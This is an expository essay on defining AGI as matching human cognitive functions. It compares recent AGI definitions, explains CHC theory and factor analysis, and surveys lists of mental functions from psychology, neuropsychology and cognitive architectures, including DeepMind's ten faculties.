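# Replicating human cognitive functions as the criterion for AGI: which functions count and how they are compared

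## What it means to say that AGI replicates human cognitive functions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability, unlike a chess program, which does only one job. Researchers and companies disagree about how broad the ability has to be and what to measure it against. On one common definition, a system is an AGI if it matches people at each kind of mental work they do, such as remembering, reasoning, focusing attention and learning. These kinds of work are called cognitive functions, though some authors call them "faculties" or "abilities".

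Two recent papers develop this definition in detail. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts any AI that reaches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" as an AGI. Versatility is the breadth of a person's skills, and proficiency is their depth. The paper lists ten abilities and turns them into a percentage score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, treats AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans and lists ten faculties. The two lists only partly overlap. For instance, Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill and touch, while Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or a robot.

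"Replicating" a function here means performing as well as people do. Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave open how a system gets its results. Whether equal performance shows that the system has the same function is a separate dispute. Neither definition covers consciousness.

### Three families of definition

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing definitions of AGI into three families. "Cognitive mirrors" define AGI by comparison with human cognition, as the two papers above do. "Economic engines" define it by the ability to do valuable work, and "adaptive generalists" define it by the ability to learn.

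The best-known economic definition of AGI is in OpenAI's charter, which a German news report, Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), dates to 2018. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system can meet this standard without meeting the cognitive one, and vice versa. A company might automate most paid work with a system that cannot remember last week's conversations, if someone arranges the work so that it doesn't need to. Conversely, a machine with the mind of one well-educated adult would still lack the training of a surgeon or a tax lawyer. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". They use "replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

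*Human-Level AI* (2014), an AI Impacts reference page on the term's ambiguities, distinguishes reproducing what a human does at any cost from doing so at human cost. A machine that needed ten billion dollars a year to do one person's thinking could meet a cognitive definition of AGI without replacing any workers.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), the main source for the learning family, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two systems begin with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could have known in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. Skill is only the product of this process, and developers can raise it greatly with enough training data, so a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence. Burnell and colleagues instead list learning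 as one of ten faculties. Chollet disagrees with the cognitive family about what to measure but still holds that general AI should be benchmarked against human intelligence.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several of these definitions. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on task performance but not under those of Hendrycks and colleagues or Chollet. The economic definition was inconclusive without data on how far AI had replaced labor. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the result is an illustration. But the reason for the split is easy to check in the claim's wording, which takes "well-educated adult" from a definition that covers ten abilities but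 requires better performance only on "many" tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues object to using people as the model of generality. They argue that evolution made humans good at what survival required and poor at much else. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, loses to programs that are not hard to write. They also consider it circular to define generality by what humans can do and then name humans as its best example. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little time, memory or data, and so can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. That seems right, but it is a stronger objection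 to the word "general" than to the measurement. Testers can drop the word and still find out whether a system matches people on each function. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this response and argue that a field that names its goal badly will aim too low.

### Where the term came from

According to Burnell and colleagues, the term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on future arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can do almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. Burnell and colleagues quote this definition without the words "industrial or military", which obscures how much it has in common with later economic definitions. Gubrud added that such systems need not copy the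 brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle.

Shane Legg, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, coined the phrase again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. He proposed it for Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence*, published in 2007. The book describes AGI as AI that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve varied, complex problems, and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. These traits are evidently modeled on the human mind, but the description does not require human-level performance, and its inclusion of learning to solve new problems is close to Chollet's view.

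Goertzel has since told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "the human level is an arbitrary point". The early researchers expected machines to pass it. Musser also distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is, which the term AGI now tends to conflate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its executives suggested that AGI might have arrived. In the remarks that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and named no test for it.

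### Functions and tasks

Testers can't observe a cognitive function directly, so they infer it from performance on a task, meaning a specific test item or activity. For example, remembering a story for a week is a function, and a particular recall test is a task that measures it. In one such test described by Hendrycks and colleagues, the AI reads a new 3,000-word short story with several characters and interlocking plots, then goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences. It then answers questions about the main events, the characters' motives and the themes, and does not need to recall the text word for word.

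*AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a trait that makes its owner good at a whole range of information-processing tasks. The range is essential because a system can pass any single task without having the ability. In a recall test, for example, the system may have seen the text in training or be able to look it up during the test. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the function it is named after. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet, the test has little construct validity because it measures the ability to search.

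A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the AI system. Without one, calling a system "human-level" relies on a guess about what people can do. A cognitive profile lists a system's scores on each cognitive function separately instead of adding them up.

### Four choices

Anyone testing whether an AI matches people function by function must choose the functions, the tasks for each, the people to compare it with, and a way to combine the scores. Aguilera Briones observes that phrases like "better than the average human" leave most of these choices unstated, along with the conditions of access and effort. Long-term memory shows how much each choice can affect the result.

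Hendrycks and colleagues count storing new information in long-term memory and retrieving it later as two of their ten abilities, and they score general knowledge as a separate ability. Burnell and colleagues treat memory as a single faculty that includes world knowledge, memory for events and skills, remembering to do something at the right moment, and discarding outdated information. They don't organize this faculty around long-term and short-term memory, because those terms refer to human brain mechanisms that an AI may not share.

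A system might know an enormous number of facts but retain nothing from one day's conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues score knowledge and storage separately, so this system would get high marks for knowledge and none for storage. If memory were treated as a single faculty, a tester who averaged all the memory tasks might place the same system above most people, because its high scores on recalling facts would offset its failure to retain conversations. Part of the failure might not appear under memory at all, because Burnell and colleagues count the inability to update old facts that a system can recall as a failure of learning.

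The choice of task alone can reverse the result. If a tester shows a language model a story and asks about it a few minutes later in the same session, the model may do well because the story is still in its context window, the text it can process at once. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as working memory. They test memory storage in a new session without external tools, and gave both GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) a score of zero.

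But suppose a product writes notes to itself and rereads them at the start of each session. The notes belong to its harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools or modules, so the notes would presumably count. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and document search as workarounds that mask a missing ability, and a tester who shared that view would probably switch the notes off. The product would then remember the story under the first procedure but not the second. Burnell and colleagues concede that their approach makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. At a minimum, they want the people in the baseline to have the same tools as the AI.

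Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their human reference, but they set the pass mark differently from one memory test to the next. In a retrieval test, such as spending 60 seconds listing words that begin with a given letter, the AI must do at least as well as the typical well-educated adult. In a storage test, the AI sees 10 to 20 words and must name them 48 hours later. To pass, it must name at least 90% of the list, and at least 90% of its answers must have been on the list. They give no figure for how many people would reach this fixed mark.

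Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States) and reporting what percentage of them the system outperforms. A system that named 12 of 20 words after two days would fail the fixed mark but could still outperform most of the sample, since people forget word lists too. Someone would still have to decide whether matching people means passing the median or the 99th percentile.

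The last decision is how to combine the functions into a total score. Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability 10% of the total, with story recall worth one percentage point. A system that scored zero on storage and full marks on everything else would therefore get 90%. They point out that such a system would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total. They also acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

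*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes another route and compares totals across a range of averaging rules, which differ in an exponent p. The general formula for an average of this kind, with ten scores s₁ to s₁₀ between 0 and 1, is

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula is the ordinary average, and the system with no storage scores 90%. With p = ½, it scores 81%. As p approaches zero, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so the system's overall score falls to zero. The lower p is, the less strength in one ability compensates for weakness in another.

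Burnell and colleagues do not calculate a total score. They hold that a system that lags behind people in even one of the ten faculties has not matched the generality of human intelligence, however well it does on the other nine. As AI Impacts pointed out about human-level AI in general, if a machine must be at least as good as a person at every mental skill, the first one to qualify will in practice be far better than people at many of them.

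## How test scores yield a list of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchy of human abilities. Psychologists built the theory over more than a century by giving people tests and studying which scores rise and fall together. Their main tool was factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations among many test scores in terms of a few underlying dimensions. Whether the theory can serve as a list of what minds do depends on what factor analysis can detect.

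### From scores to factors

Suppose a thousand people take the same twenty tests, including vocabulary, arithmetic and picture puzzles. For each pair of tests, a researcher calculates the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is positive if people who do well on one test tend to do well on the other. Twenty tests give 190 correlations, and with cognitive tests nearly all are positive, even when the tests seem to have little in common. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* ranks this pattern, the "positive manifold", among the most replicated findings in psychology.

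Factor analysis looks for a small number of dimensions, or factors, that would reproduce the table of correlations. The simplest version has one factor. The researcher puts every test on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and writes a person's score on test i as

zᵢ = λᵢg + uᵢ

Here g is the person's position on the factor, and λᵢ is the test's loading, or how strongly its scores depend on the factor. uᵢ covers everything specific to the test, including luck. By assumption, the uᵢ are uncorrelated with g and with one another, so any correlation between two tests must come from g and equals the product of their loadings.

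If three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the model predicts correlations of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences in people's scores that the factor accounts for, which is 64% for the first test, 49% for the second and 36% for the third.

In practice the researcher starts with the correlations and works back to the loadings. For the first test, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, and the loading is the square root, 0.8. Three correlations are just enough to fix three loadings, so a good fit with three tests is no evidence that the model is right. A fourth test allows a check. If its loading is 0.5, it should correlate at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 with the first, second and third tests. If the third and fourth tests both involve turning shapes around in the mind, however, their actual correlation might be 0.60, which one factor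 can't explain. The researcher then adds a second factor on which only those two tests load, and might name it "spatial ability" based on an interpretation of what the tests have in common, since the calculation supplies only the loadings.

A large collection of tests usually yields several of these narrower factors. The factors also correlate with one another, so the researcher can repeat the analysis on the factors themselves to find broader ones.

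### From Spearman to CHC theory

The list of abilities grew as psychologists wrote more tests. Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics* begins its history with Charles Spearman, who in 1904 analyzed scores on tasks much like schoolwork. He found that one general factor, now known as g, explained the correlations between scores quite well, leaving something specific to each test. In 1938 Louis Thurstone gave a wider range of tests to a larger group of college students and found seven narrower factors: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number facility, spatial visualization, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. Later researchers showed that the two results were compatible, since a score can depend on both a general factor and a narrower one.

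In 1966 John Horn and Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, which is knowledge acquired from one's culture. The two correlate highly, but fluid intelligence peaks earlier in life. Horn's later version of the theory had eight broad abilities, about 80 narrow ones and no general factor.

John Carroll's *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) reanalyzed 460 datasets from almost a century of research and arranged the factors in three levels, or strata. The general factor is at the top. Below it are eight broad abilities: fluid intelligence, crystallized intelligence, general memory and learning, visual perception, auditory perception, retrieval, cognitive speediness and processing speed. Each covers 4 to 14 narrow abilities. Fluid intelligence, for example, covers deduction, induction, quantitative reasoning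 and speed of reasoning. Kyllonen notes that Carroll combined findings from different datasets mainly by making informed but subjective judgments about how much their content overlapped.

CHC theory merges Carroll's model with Cattell and Horn's, partly for convenience. McGrew (2023) reports in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* that the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the joint name with Horn and Carroll in 1999, while two commercial test batteries that drew on their work were in preparation. Horn and Carroll still disagreed about whether g exists, and both came to dislike a name that implied they had resolved their disagreement. McGrew, who worked with both, now recommends the plural "CHC theories".

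The middle level has kept growing. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* describes a recent version with 17 broad abilities, three of them unconfirmed, including touch. Versions differ slightly, but a list of this length usually contains:

- fluid reasoning, comprehension-knowledge (the newer name for crystallized intelligence), quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge of a particular field
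- working memory, learning efficiency and retrieval fluency
- visual processing, auditory processing, smell and touch
- kinesthetic ability, which is sensing the position and movement of one's own body, and psychomotor ability, which is coordinating movements
- processing speed, reaction and decision speed, and the speed of bodily movement

Evidence for these abilities is uneven. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* lists about eight that CHC-based work typically includes, and smell, touch and movement are not among them. Carroll considered smell, touch and the control of movement to be outside the study of cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and motor skill, which is closer to Carroll's view of what is cognitive than to the current theory.

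Anyone using the theory to test machines has to make further decisions of this kind. Kyllonen, writing for an OECD project on AI and work, recommends the broad abilities as a useful level for evaluating AI but would give less weight to speed, movement and the senses. Kyllonen also doubts that an AI test needs a memory factor, because the usual memory tests involve arbitrary lists, which technology has made less necessary to memorize. Hendrycks and colleagues score both speed and memory. Both proposals start from the same research on how people's test scores group together, but that research can't determine which groups matter in a machine.

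### How the tests shape the factors

Wendy Johnson, who helped develop a rival to CHC theory, has written that "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it". If no test in a battery involves music, for instance, the analysis can't produce a musical factor, however much people differ in musical ability.

One of McGrew's analyses shows how adding tests of an ability can make it appear as a clear factor. Carroll had analyzed 29 tests from one edition of the Woodcock–Johnson, a commercial battery, and found a weak factor that he tentatively called "language". It rested mostly on one test of writing speed, which had a loading of 0.68, while a test of sounding out words loaded at only 0.20. McGrew and Carroll then worked on 46 tests from the next edition, using the scores of 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. The new set had more tests of spelling, reading and editing, and in the final model,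 which McGrew completed in 2022, the weak factor became a clear reading-and-writing factor. Sounding out words now loaded at 0.58.

The same test data can also yield different lists of abilities depending on the statistical model. McGrew's main model separated speed on simple mental tasks from speed on academic ones. In two other models of the same data, the two speed factors correlated negatively, which made little sense, so McGrew merged them into one.

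Emotional intelligence became a candidate late for a similar reason. Kyllonen dates the concept to 1993, the year of Carroll's book, so Carroll had no body of tests for it to reanalyze. Carolyn MacCann and colleagues later gave people six tests of perceiving, understanding and managing emotions alongside conventional ability tests, and found a distinct emotional factor. McGrew reports that others have proposed making some version of it a standard part of CHC theory, which may now happen.

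The factors are still not arbitrary. Scores on tests of vocabulary and general knowledge have correlated in study after study, and a researcher's preferences can't make unrelated tests correlate. But a list derived this way can include only abilities that the collection of tests measures.

### The critics of CHC theory

Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory "the most empirically validated model of human intelligence" and refer readers to two papers on its limitations, one by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom. That paper appeared in a 2019 special issue of *Applied Measurement in Education* devoted to criticism of the theory. Kyllonen's summary of the issue begins with the complaint that the theory includes too many abilities with too little justification, and the recommendation that researchers replicate them with tests from outside the Woodcock–Johnson battery.

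Another objection is that the general factor often explains more of the variation in a test's scores than the broad ability the test belongs to. If so, a psychologist who reads a person's broad scores as a pattern of separate strengths and weaknesses is mostly reading the same general factor several times, plus some error. Figures from McGrew, who defends the theory, give this objection some support. In the 46-test analysis, 35 tests had loadings of at least 0.50 on the general factor. After the model accounted for that factor, only one test loaded that strongly on fluid reasoning.

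The objection applies less clearly to AI, because a system's scores need not move together as people's do.

Critics have also called the evidence circular. Test authors used Cattell and Horn's theory, and later CHC theory, to design the Woodcock–Johnson, then used its results to confirm the theory. McGrew, who co-authored the battery's fourth edition and *A Definition of AGI*, accepts the gist of the criticism for the early years but calls it "now moot" because the theory has become the common property of researchers and testers. McGrew also points to an analysis of six batteries, with more than 3,900 people, that supported the theory's classification of 65 of 66 tests.

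The second reply is better than the first, because wider use does not make a theory less circular. The study of six batteries answers the objection that everything depends on one product. But according to McGrew, most major intelligence tests are now based on CHC theory, so agreement among them may partly reflect test authors' skill at writing tests to fit the theory. Carroll's 460 datasets are stronger evidence on this point because they largely predate the first battery designed around Cattell and Horn's abilities.

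The same scores can also be divided in other ways. Johnson and Thomas Bouchard's model puts three large factors under g, for verbal ability, perception and the mental rotation of images. It has fitted some datasets slightly better than CHC theory has. Kyllonen does not think a small advantage on a few datasets justifies switching, and Johnson does not claim that the model's factors are the mind's true divisions. CHC theory is a reasonable starting point for an AGI test.

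### Is the general factor a cause?

Psychologists agree that scores on different tests correlate and that a general factor, g, can summarize the correlations, but they disagree about what, if anything, g corresponds to in a person. Spearman thought it might be a kind of mental energy, and others have suggested mental speed or working memory. Carroll suspected a biological property that affects how quickly and efficiently people process information, but conceded that g might be a "mathematical artifact". Horn was sure that g was only a statistical abstraction.

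In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation that doesn't require a general ability. He suggested that each test draws on a sample of many small mental elements, which he called bonds, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap. For example, suppose three mental processes, A, B and C, vary equally and independently from person to person. One test depends on A and B, another on B and C, and a third on A and C. Any two tests share one of their two processes, so every correlation is 0.5. A one-factor model fits these correlations perfectly, with a loading of about 0.71 for each test, even though no process is common to all three tests.

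Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed this idea into process overlap theory. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that, in their theory, a test item usually needs several processes, some general and some specific to a kind of material, such as words or images. No single process is necessary for every item. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, the main difference from Thomson's view is that tests draw on the general processes, such as controlling attention, more often than on the specific ones, so the general processes account for most of the overlap.

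Under process-overlap theory, a person can make up for a weak specific process with another process in the same domain, but not for a weak general process with a different general one (*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*). Someone with poor control of attention would therefore do badly on many otherwise unrelated tests. On this view, g is an index of abilities that arise from a network of connected processes and is not itself a psychological attribute (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019, *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*).

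Han van der Maas and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2006, known as mutualism. In their model, abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. A child with a larger vocabulary learns more from reading, for instance, and reading adds to the child's vocabulary. Suppose two abilities have independent potentials, K₁ and K₂, and each ends up at its own potential plus a fraction m of the other ability's final level:

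x₁ = K₁ + mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + mx₁

If the two potentials vary equally among people, the correlation between the finished abilities is 2m/(1 + m²). When m = 0.3, the correlation is about 0.55, even though there was no general ability at the start.

Correlations from a single testing session don't easily distinguish these explanations, because all of them predict positive correlations. Following people over time provides different evidence. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* analyzes data from 101 young adults who did nine cognitive tasks on 100 occasions over six months. The data show which of each person's scores rose and fell together from day to day. These patterns differed from one person to another and from the usual pattern found by comparing people. The general factor was much less prominent within individuals than between them.

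That result counts against treating the hierarchy as a diagram of an individual mind, but it counts less against a general cause. If g reflects a stable property of the brain, it will hardly change in six months, so daily ups and downs won't reveal it. Some psychologists have argued that a factor can cause differences between people without causing anything within one person. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger rejects this position, and *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015) discusses it in reply to him.

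A few tests per ability may therefore not be enough to assess an AI. A person who does well on one reasoning test will probably do well on the next. If that is because of how human cognitive processes overlap or how children develop, an AI with different processes and training might pass the first test and fail the second. Testers would then have to cover each ability more thoroughly than they would for a person.

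### Abilities that leave no factor

Factor analysis can only detect abilities on which people's scores differ. Suppose a test asks whether a cup still exists after someone puts it behind a screen. Every healthy adult gets it right, so the scores don't vary and can't correlate with scores on other tests. The test produces no factor, and a test author would normally drop it as useless. Yet knowing that hidden objects continue to exist is a basic part of human cognition, and a robot would struggle without it.

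Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009) argue in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* that studies of correlations would find nothing in a population of identical people. They compare this with the heritability of height, which is the share of the differences in height that comes from genetic differences. If an epidemic left one survivor, height would no longer have a heritability, although the survivor would still have genes and a height. Similarly, if everyone had identical minds, there would be no factors, but people could still remember, reason and see.

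OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021) applied this to machines. Its executive summary notes that testers rarely assess basic skills in adults because people without severe disabilities hardly differ in them, but an AI system may lack them. Its examples were finding one's way through a complex physical environment, understanding basic language and knowing the basic rules of the world. The reasoning still holds, though the language example is out of date. In the same project, Cheke, Halina and Crosby discuss "common sense" skills such as remembering where things are and keeping track of objects.

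Abilities that do appear in CHC theory have a milder form of the problem. Learning efficiency shows up as a factor because people differ in how well they learn new material. But the first step of the analysis sets the average score on every test to 0, which removes the level of performance the whole sample shares. The factor therefore measures how well people learn relative to each other, not how much even the slowest healthy learner retains. GPT-5 lacked this basic level of retention in Hendrycks and colleagues' storage tests.

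Researchers could recover some of these abilities by testing a more varied group, such as infants or people with brain injuries. The sample for the Woodcock–Johnson's third edition ranged in age from 2 to over 90. But a factor that appears when toddlers and adults take the same tests may mostly reflect age, since nearly all abilities improve as children grow up.

A function can also fail to appear as a factor even when people differ in it. *Illusory Essences* reports that different tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and want, barely correlate with each other. The tests may be poor, or the term may cover several unrelated skills. Hendrycks and colleagues include theory of mind as part of reasoning, so they need a reason other than a shared factor to count it in their score.

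A shared factor also doesn't prove that two tests depend on the same mental process, as the process overlap example above shows. When scores on two tests were uncorrelated, Carroll inferred that the underlying processes were probably different, but he was much slower to infer from a correlation that they were the same. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) nevertheless warns against discarding data from comparisons between people. Such comparisons helped to establish that smoking causes cancer, and they can rule out theories of the mind that predict the wrong correlations.

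Another branch of psychology starts from what people have in common. Borsboom and Haslbeck describe the two traditions as a reversal of figure and ground. A psychologist who measures working memory capacity is interested only in the differences between people, whereas a cognitive scientist studying how working memory operates may find those differences a nuisance. Experimenters usually treat them as noise and look for processes that work the same way in everyone.

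## Lists drawn from laboratory psychology and neuroscience

To find processes that work the same way in everyone, experimenters change one feature of a task and measure how performance changes. Suppose people have to remember a row of digits while doing another task. If a task with words makes them forget the digits, but an equally hard task with shapes doesn't, remembering digits probably shares a process with handling words. This reasoning works even if everyone's memory is equally good.

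Brain imaging adds evidence about which regions are active together, and brain damage sometimes removes one function while leaving another intact. Burnell and colleagues drew on all these methods, and on computer models of cognition, to compile DeepMind's list of ten faculties.

### How patients separate two functions

Psychologists call it a dissociation when a patient can do one task but not another. A dissociation in a single patient can't prove that the tasks depend on different functions, because the failed task may just be harder. For example, both tasks might use the same mental resource, of which healthy people have 100 units, with task A needing 70 and task B 40. A patient with 50 units left would fail A and pass B, even though only one function exists. But no loss of units could make a patient fail B and pass A. If researchers find patients of both kinds, which they call a double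 dissociation, a difference in difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

The classic example is the separation of short-term from long-term memory. The surgeon William Scoville treated the severe epilepsy of Henry Molaison, known to researchers for decades as H.M., by removing tissue from the medial temporal lobes on both sides of the brain. The seizures eased, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, he could still hold information in mind for about 30 seconds.

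Alan Baddeley and Elizabeth Warrington later gave a range of memory tests to amnesic patients whom Warrington had chosen because their loss of long-term memory was unusually pure. These patients' short-term memory was intact (*Developing the Concept of Working Memory*). Warrington and Tim Shallice found the reverse pattern in a few other patients, who could repeat back only about two digits but could still learn new information, and whose language and thinking seemed normal. The amnesic patients had damage to the medial temporal lobe, while the others had damage to the left parietal region (*Verbal Working Memory as Emergent from Language Comprehension and Production*).

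Warrington and Shallice's patients were also a problem for the simple theory that information must pass through a short-term store to reach long-term memory. If that were true, people with a badly damaged short-term store should have had trouble learning.

Amnesia also seemed to show that memory for skills is separate from memory for facts. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked Molaison to trace the outline of a star while seeing it only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though he never remembered having done the task before. *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* reports that patients with this kind of damage can still learn procedures, and concludes that memory is not a single ability.

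*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* objects that Molaison received and used spoken instructions every day, so the tracing relied on knowledge as well as practice. This is a fair objection to the idea that skill needs no knowledge of facts. But his improvement lasted from one day to the next and his memory of the sessions did not, so the two kinds of memory were still separate.

### Earlier lists

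Researchers listed mental functions well before DeepMind did. Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI and cognitive science, complained that psychologists were focusing on narrow disputes and neglecting the mind as a whole. In 1980 and again in 1990, he listed 13 criteria that the human mind meets and that a theory of the mind should explain. In 2003, John Anderson and Christian Lebiere condensed these into 12 criteria, which they called the Newell Test. Nine concern what a mind can do, such as responding flexibly, acting in real time, using vast knowledge, speaking a language, learning and being aware of itself. The other three are that the mind develops from childhood, could have evolved and can run on a brain.

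Anderson and Lebiere intended the test for theories of human cognition. They gave their own theory, ACT-R, low marks on five criteria, including language. An AI system could fail the criteria for childhood development and evolution without lacking any ability, so those two are of little use in a test of AGI.

A 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee led to a list meant for machines. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel, Goertzel and colleagues (2012) named 14 areas of human competence: perception, actuation (movement and tool use), memory, learning, reasoning, planning, attention, motivation, emotion, communication, social interaction, modeling oneself and others, building and creation, and handling quantities. They thought testers needed such a list because people who start from a particular test environment tend to choose only tasks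 that suit it. For instance, a tester who works entirely in text may never think of navigation.

Adams and colleagues called their list of competencies intuitive and considered a precise one "beyond the scope of current science". They recommended exploring a wide range of competencies over adopting any one list. Their own list included altruism, empathy and the ability to put off a reward, whereas DeepMind's taxonomy has no faculty for motivation or emotion. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as taking risks or acting on human values, and leave tests of these propensities for separate work.

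In 2017 John Laird, Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a "standard model of the mind", which researchers now call the common model of cognition. It describes the parts of a mind and how they connect, and does not list everything a mind can do. A brain-imaging study of Parkinson's disease, *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, matches its five components to regions of the brain:

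- long-term memory: the hippocampus and medial temporal lobe
- working memory: the prefrontal cortex
- procedural memory, or memory for skills: the basal ganglia
- perception: the visual, auditory and other sensory areas
- action: the motor cortex

The same study cites an analysis of brain recordings from 200 people, in which the common model's predicted connections fitted the data better than the alternatives did. This supports the model as a rough description of how large brain regions communicate. It doesn't show that a mind has only five functions, because researchers can compare only the models that someone has proposed.

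Reasoning, attention and social cognition are not among the five components. The model's proposers expected such gaps. *2017 Symposium*, a University of Southern California (USC ICT) web page for a meeting about the model, explains that a part is often missing because researchers lack consensus on it, not because it is considered unimportant. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, question whether the proposers had good enough evidence that the field was converging. A list limited to what researchers agree on is a poor guide to what an AGI test should cover, because a system could have every function on the list and still lack one that psychologists are arguing about.

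### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues aimed for breadth instead of consensus. They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, though they say that researchers still need to test this. They describe eight of the faculties as basic building blocks:

- Perception is taking in and processing sensory information. It ranges from detecting edges, colors and pitch to recognizing objects and following the events in a video.
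- Generation is producing text, speech and actions, including moving a body or robot, operating a computer and using tools. It also covers internal thoughts.
- Attention is focusing limited mental resources. It includes how much a system can focus on at once, whether it can ignore distractions, and whether it notices unexpected changes.
- Learning is acquiring knowledge and skills, for example by forming concepts, practicing, watching others, or experiencing rewards and punishments.
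- Memory is keeping track of information over time, including facts, events, skills and plans.
- Reasoning is drawing valid conclusions, whether by deduction, by generalizing from examples, by analogy, by finding the most likely explanation or by calculation.
- Metacognition is knowing about one's own thinking and controlling it. Examples are judging how likely an answer is to be right, noticing a mistake and knowing where a piece of information came from.
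- Executive functions direct thought and action toward a goal. They include planning, suppressing a habitual response, switching between tasks and manipulating information in working memory.

Generation covers only how well a system carries out an action, not how well it chooses one. A robot that tries to pour tea into a cup and spills it has failed at generation, but one that plans to pour the tea into the sugar bowl and does so without spilling has chosen the wrong action.

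The other two faculties are composites, which depend on several basic ones. Problem solving includes mathematics, writing algorithms, finding patterns in unfamiliar puzzles, making scientific discoveries, and everyday reasoning about time, space and causes. It also includes intuitive physics, such as knowing that a hidden object still exists. Factor analysis misses this ability in healthy adults. Social cognition covers reading faces and tones of voice, theory of mind, and social skills such as cooperation and negotiation. It also includes deception and persuasion, with a warning that they could be harmful.

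Burnell and colleagues' policy is to leave open how a system gets its results, but they make an exception for reasoning, which they say would not usually include "automatic pattern matching". A tester who sees only correct answers can't tell whether a system reached them by matching patterns.

#### Speed and creativity

Speed is not one of the ten faculties, although Burnell and colleagues accept that it matters and is partly cognitive. A self-driving car must spot a hazard in time, and a system that fixes a programming bug in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. But speed also depends on hardware and the network, so the same model could become faster if its owner bought better chips. Burnell and colleagues therefore want testers to measure response speed across all the faculties.

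The taxonomy leaves out creativity because researchers disagree about what it is and how to measure it. A common definition requires a creative product to be both new and good. Judgments of what is good are subjective and vary by field, especially when nobody has seen anything like the product before. Novelty and quality may also be features of intelligent behavior in general. The taxonomy still covers some of what creativity needs, including world knowledge, problem solving and the ability to produce many different ideas, which it lists under executive functions.

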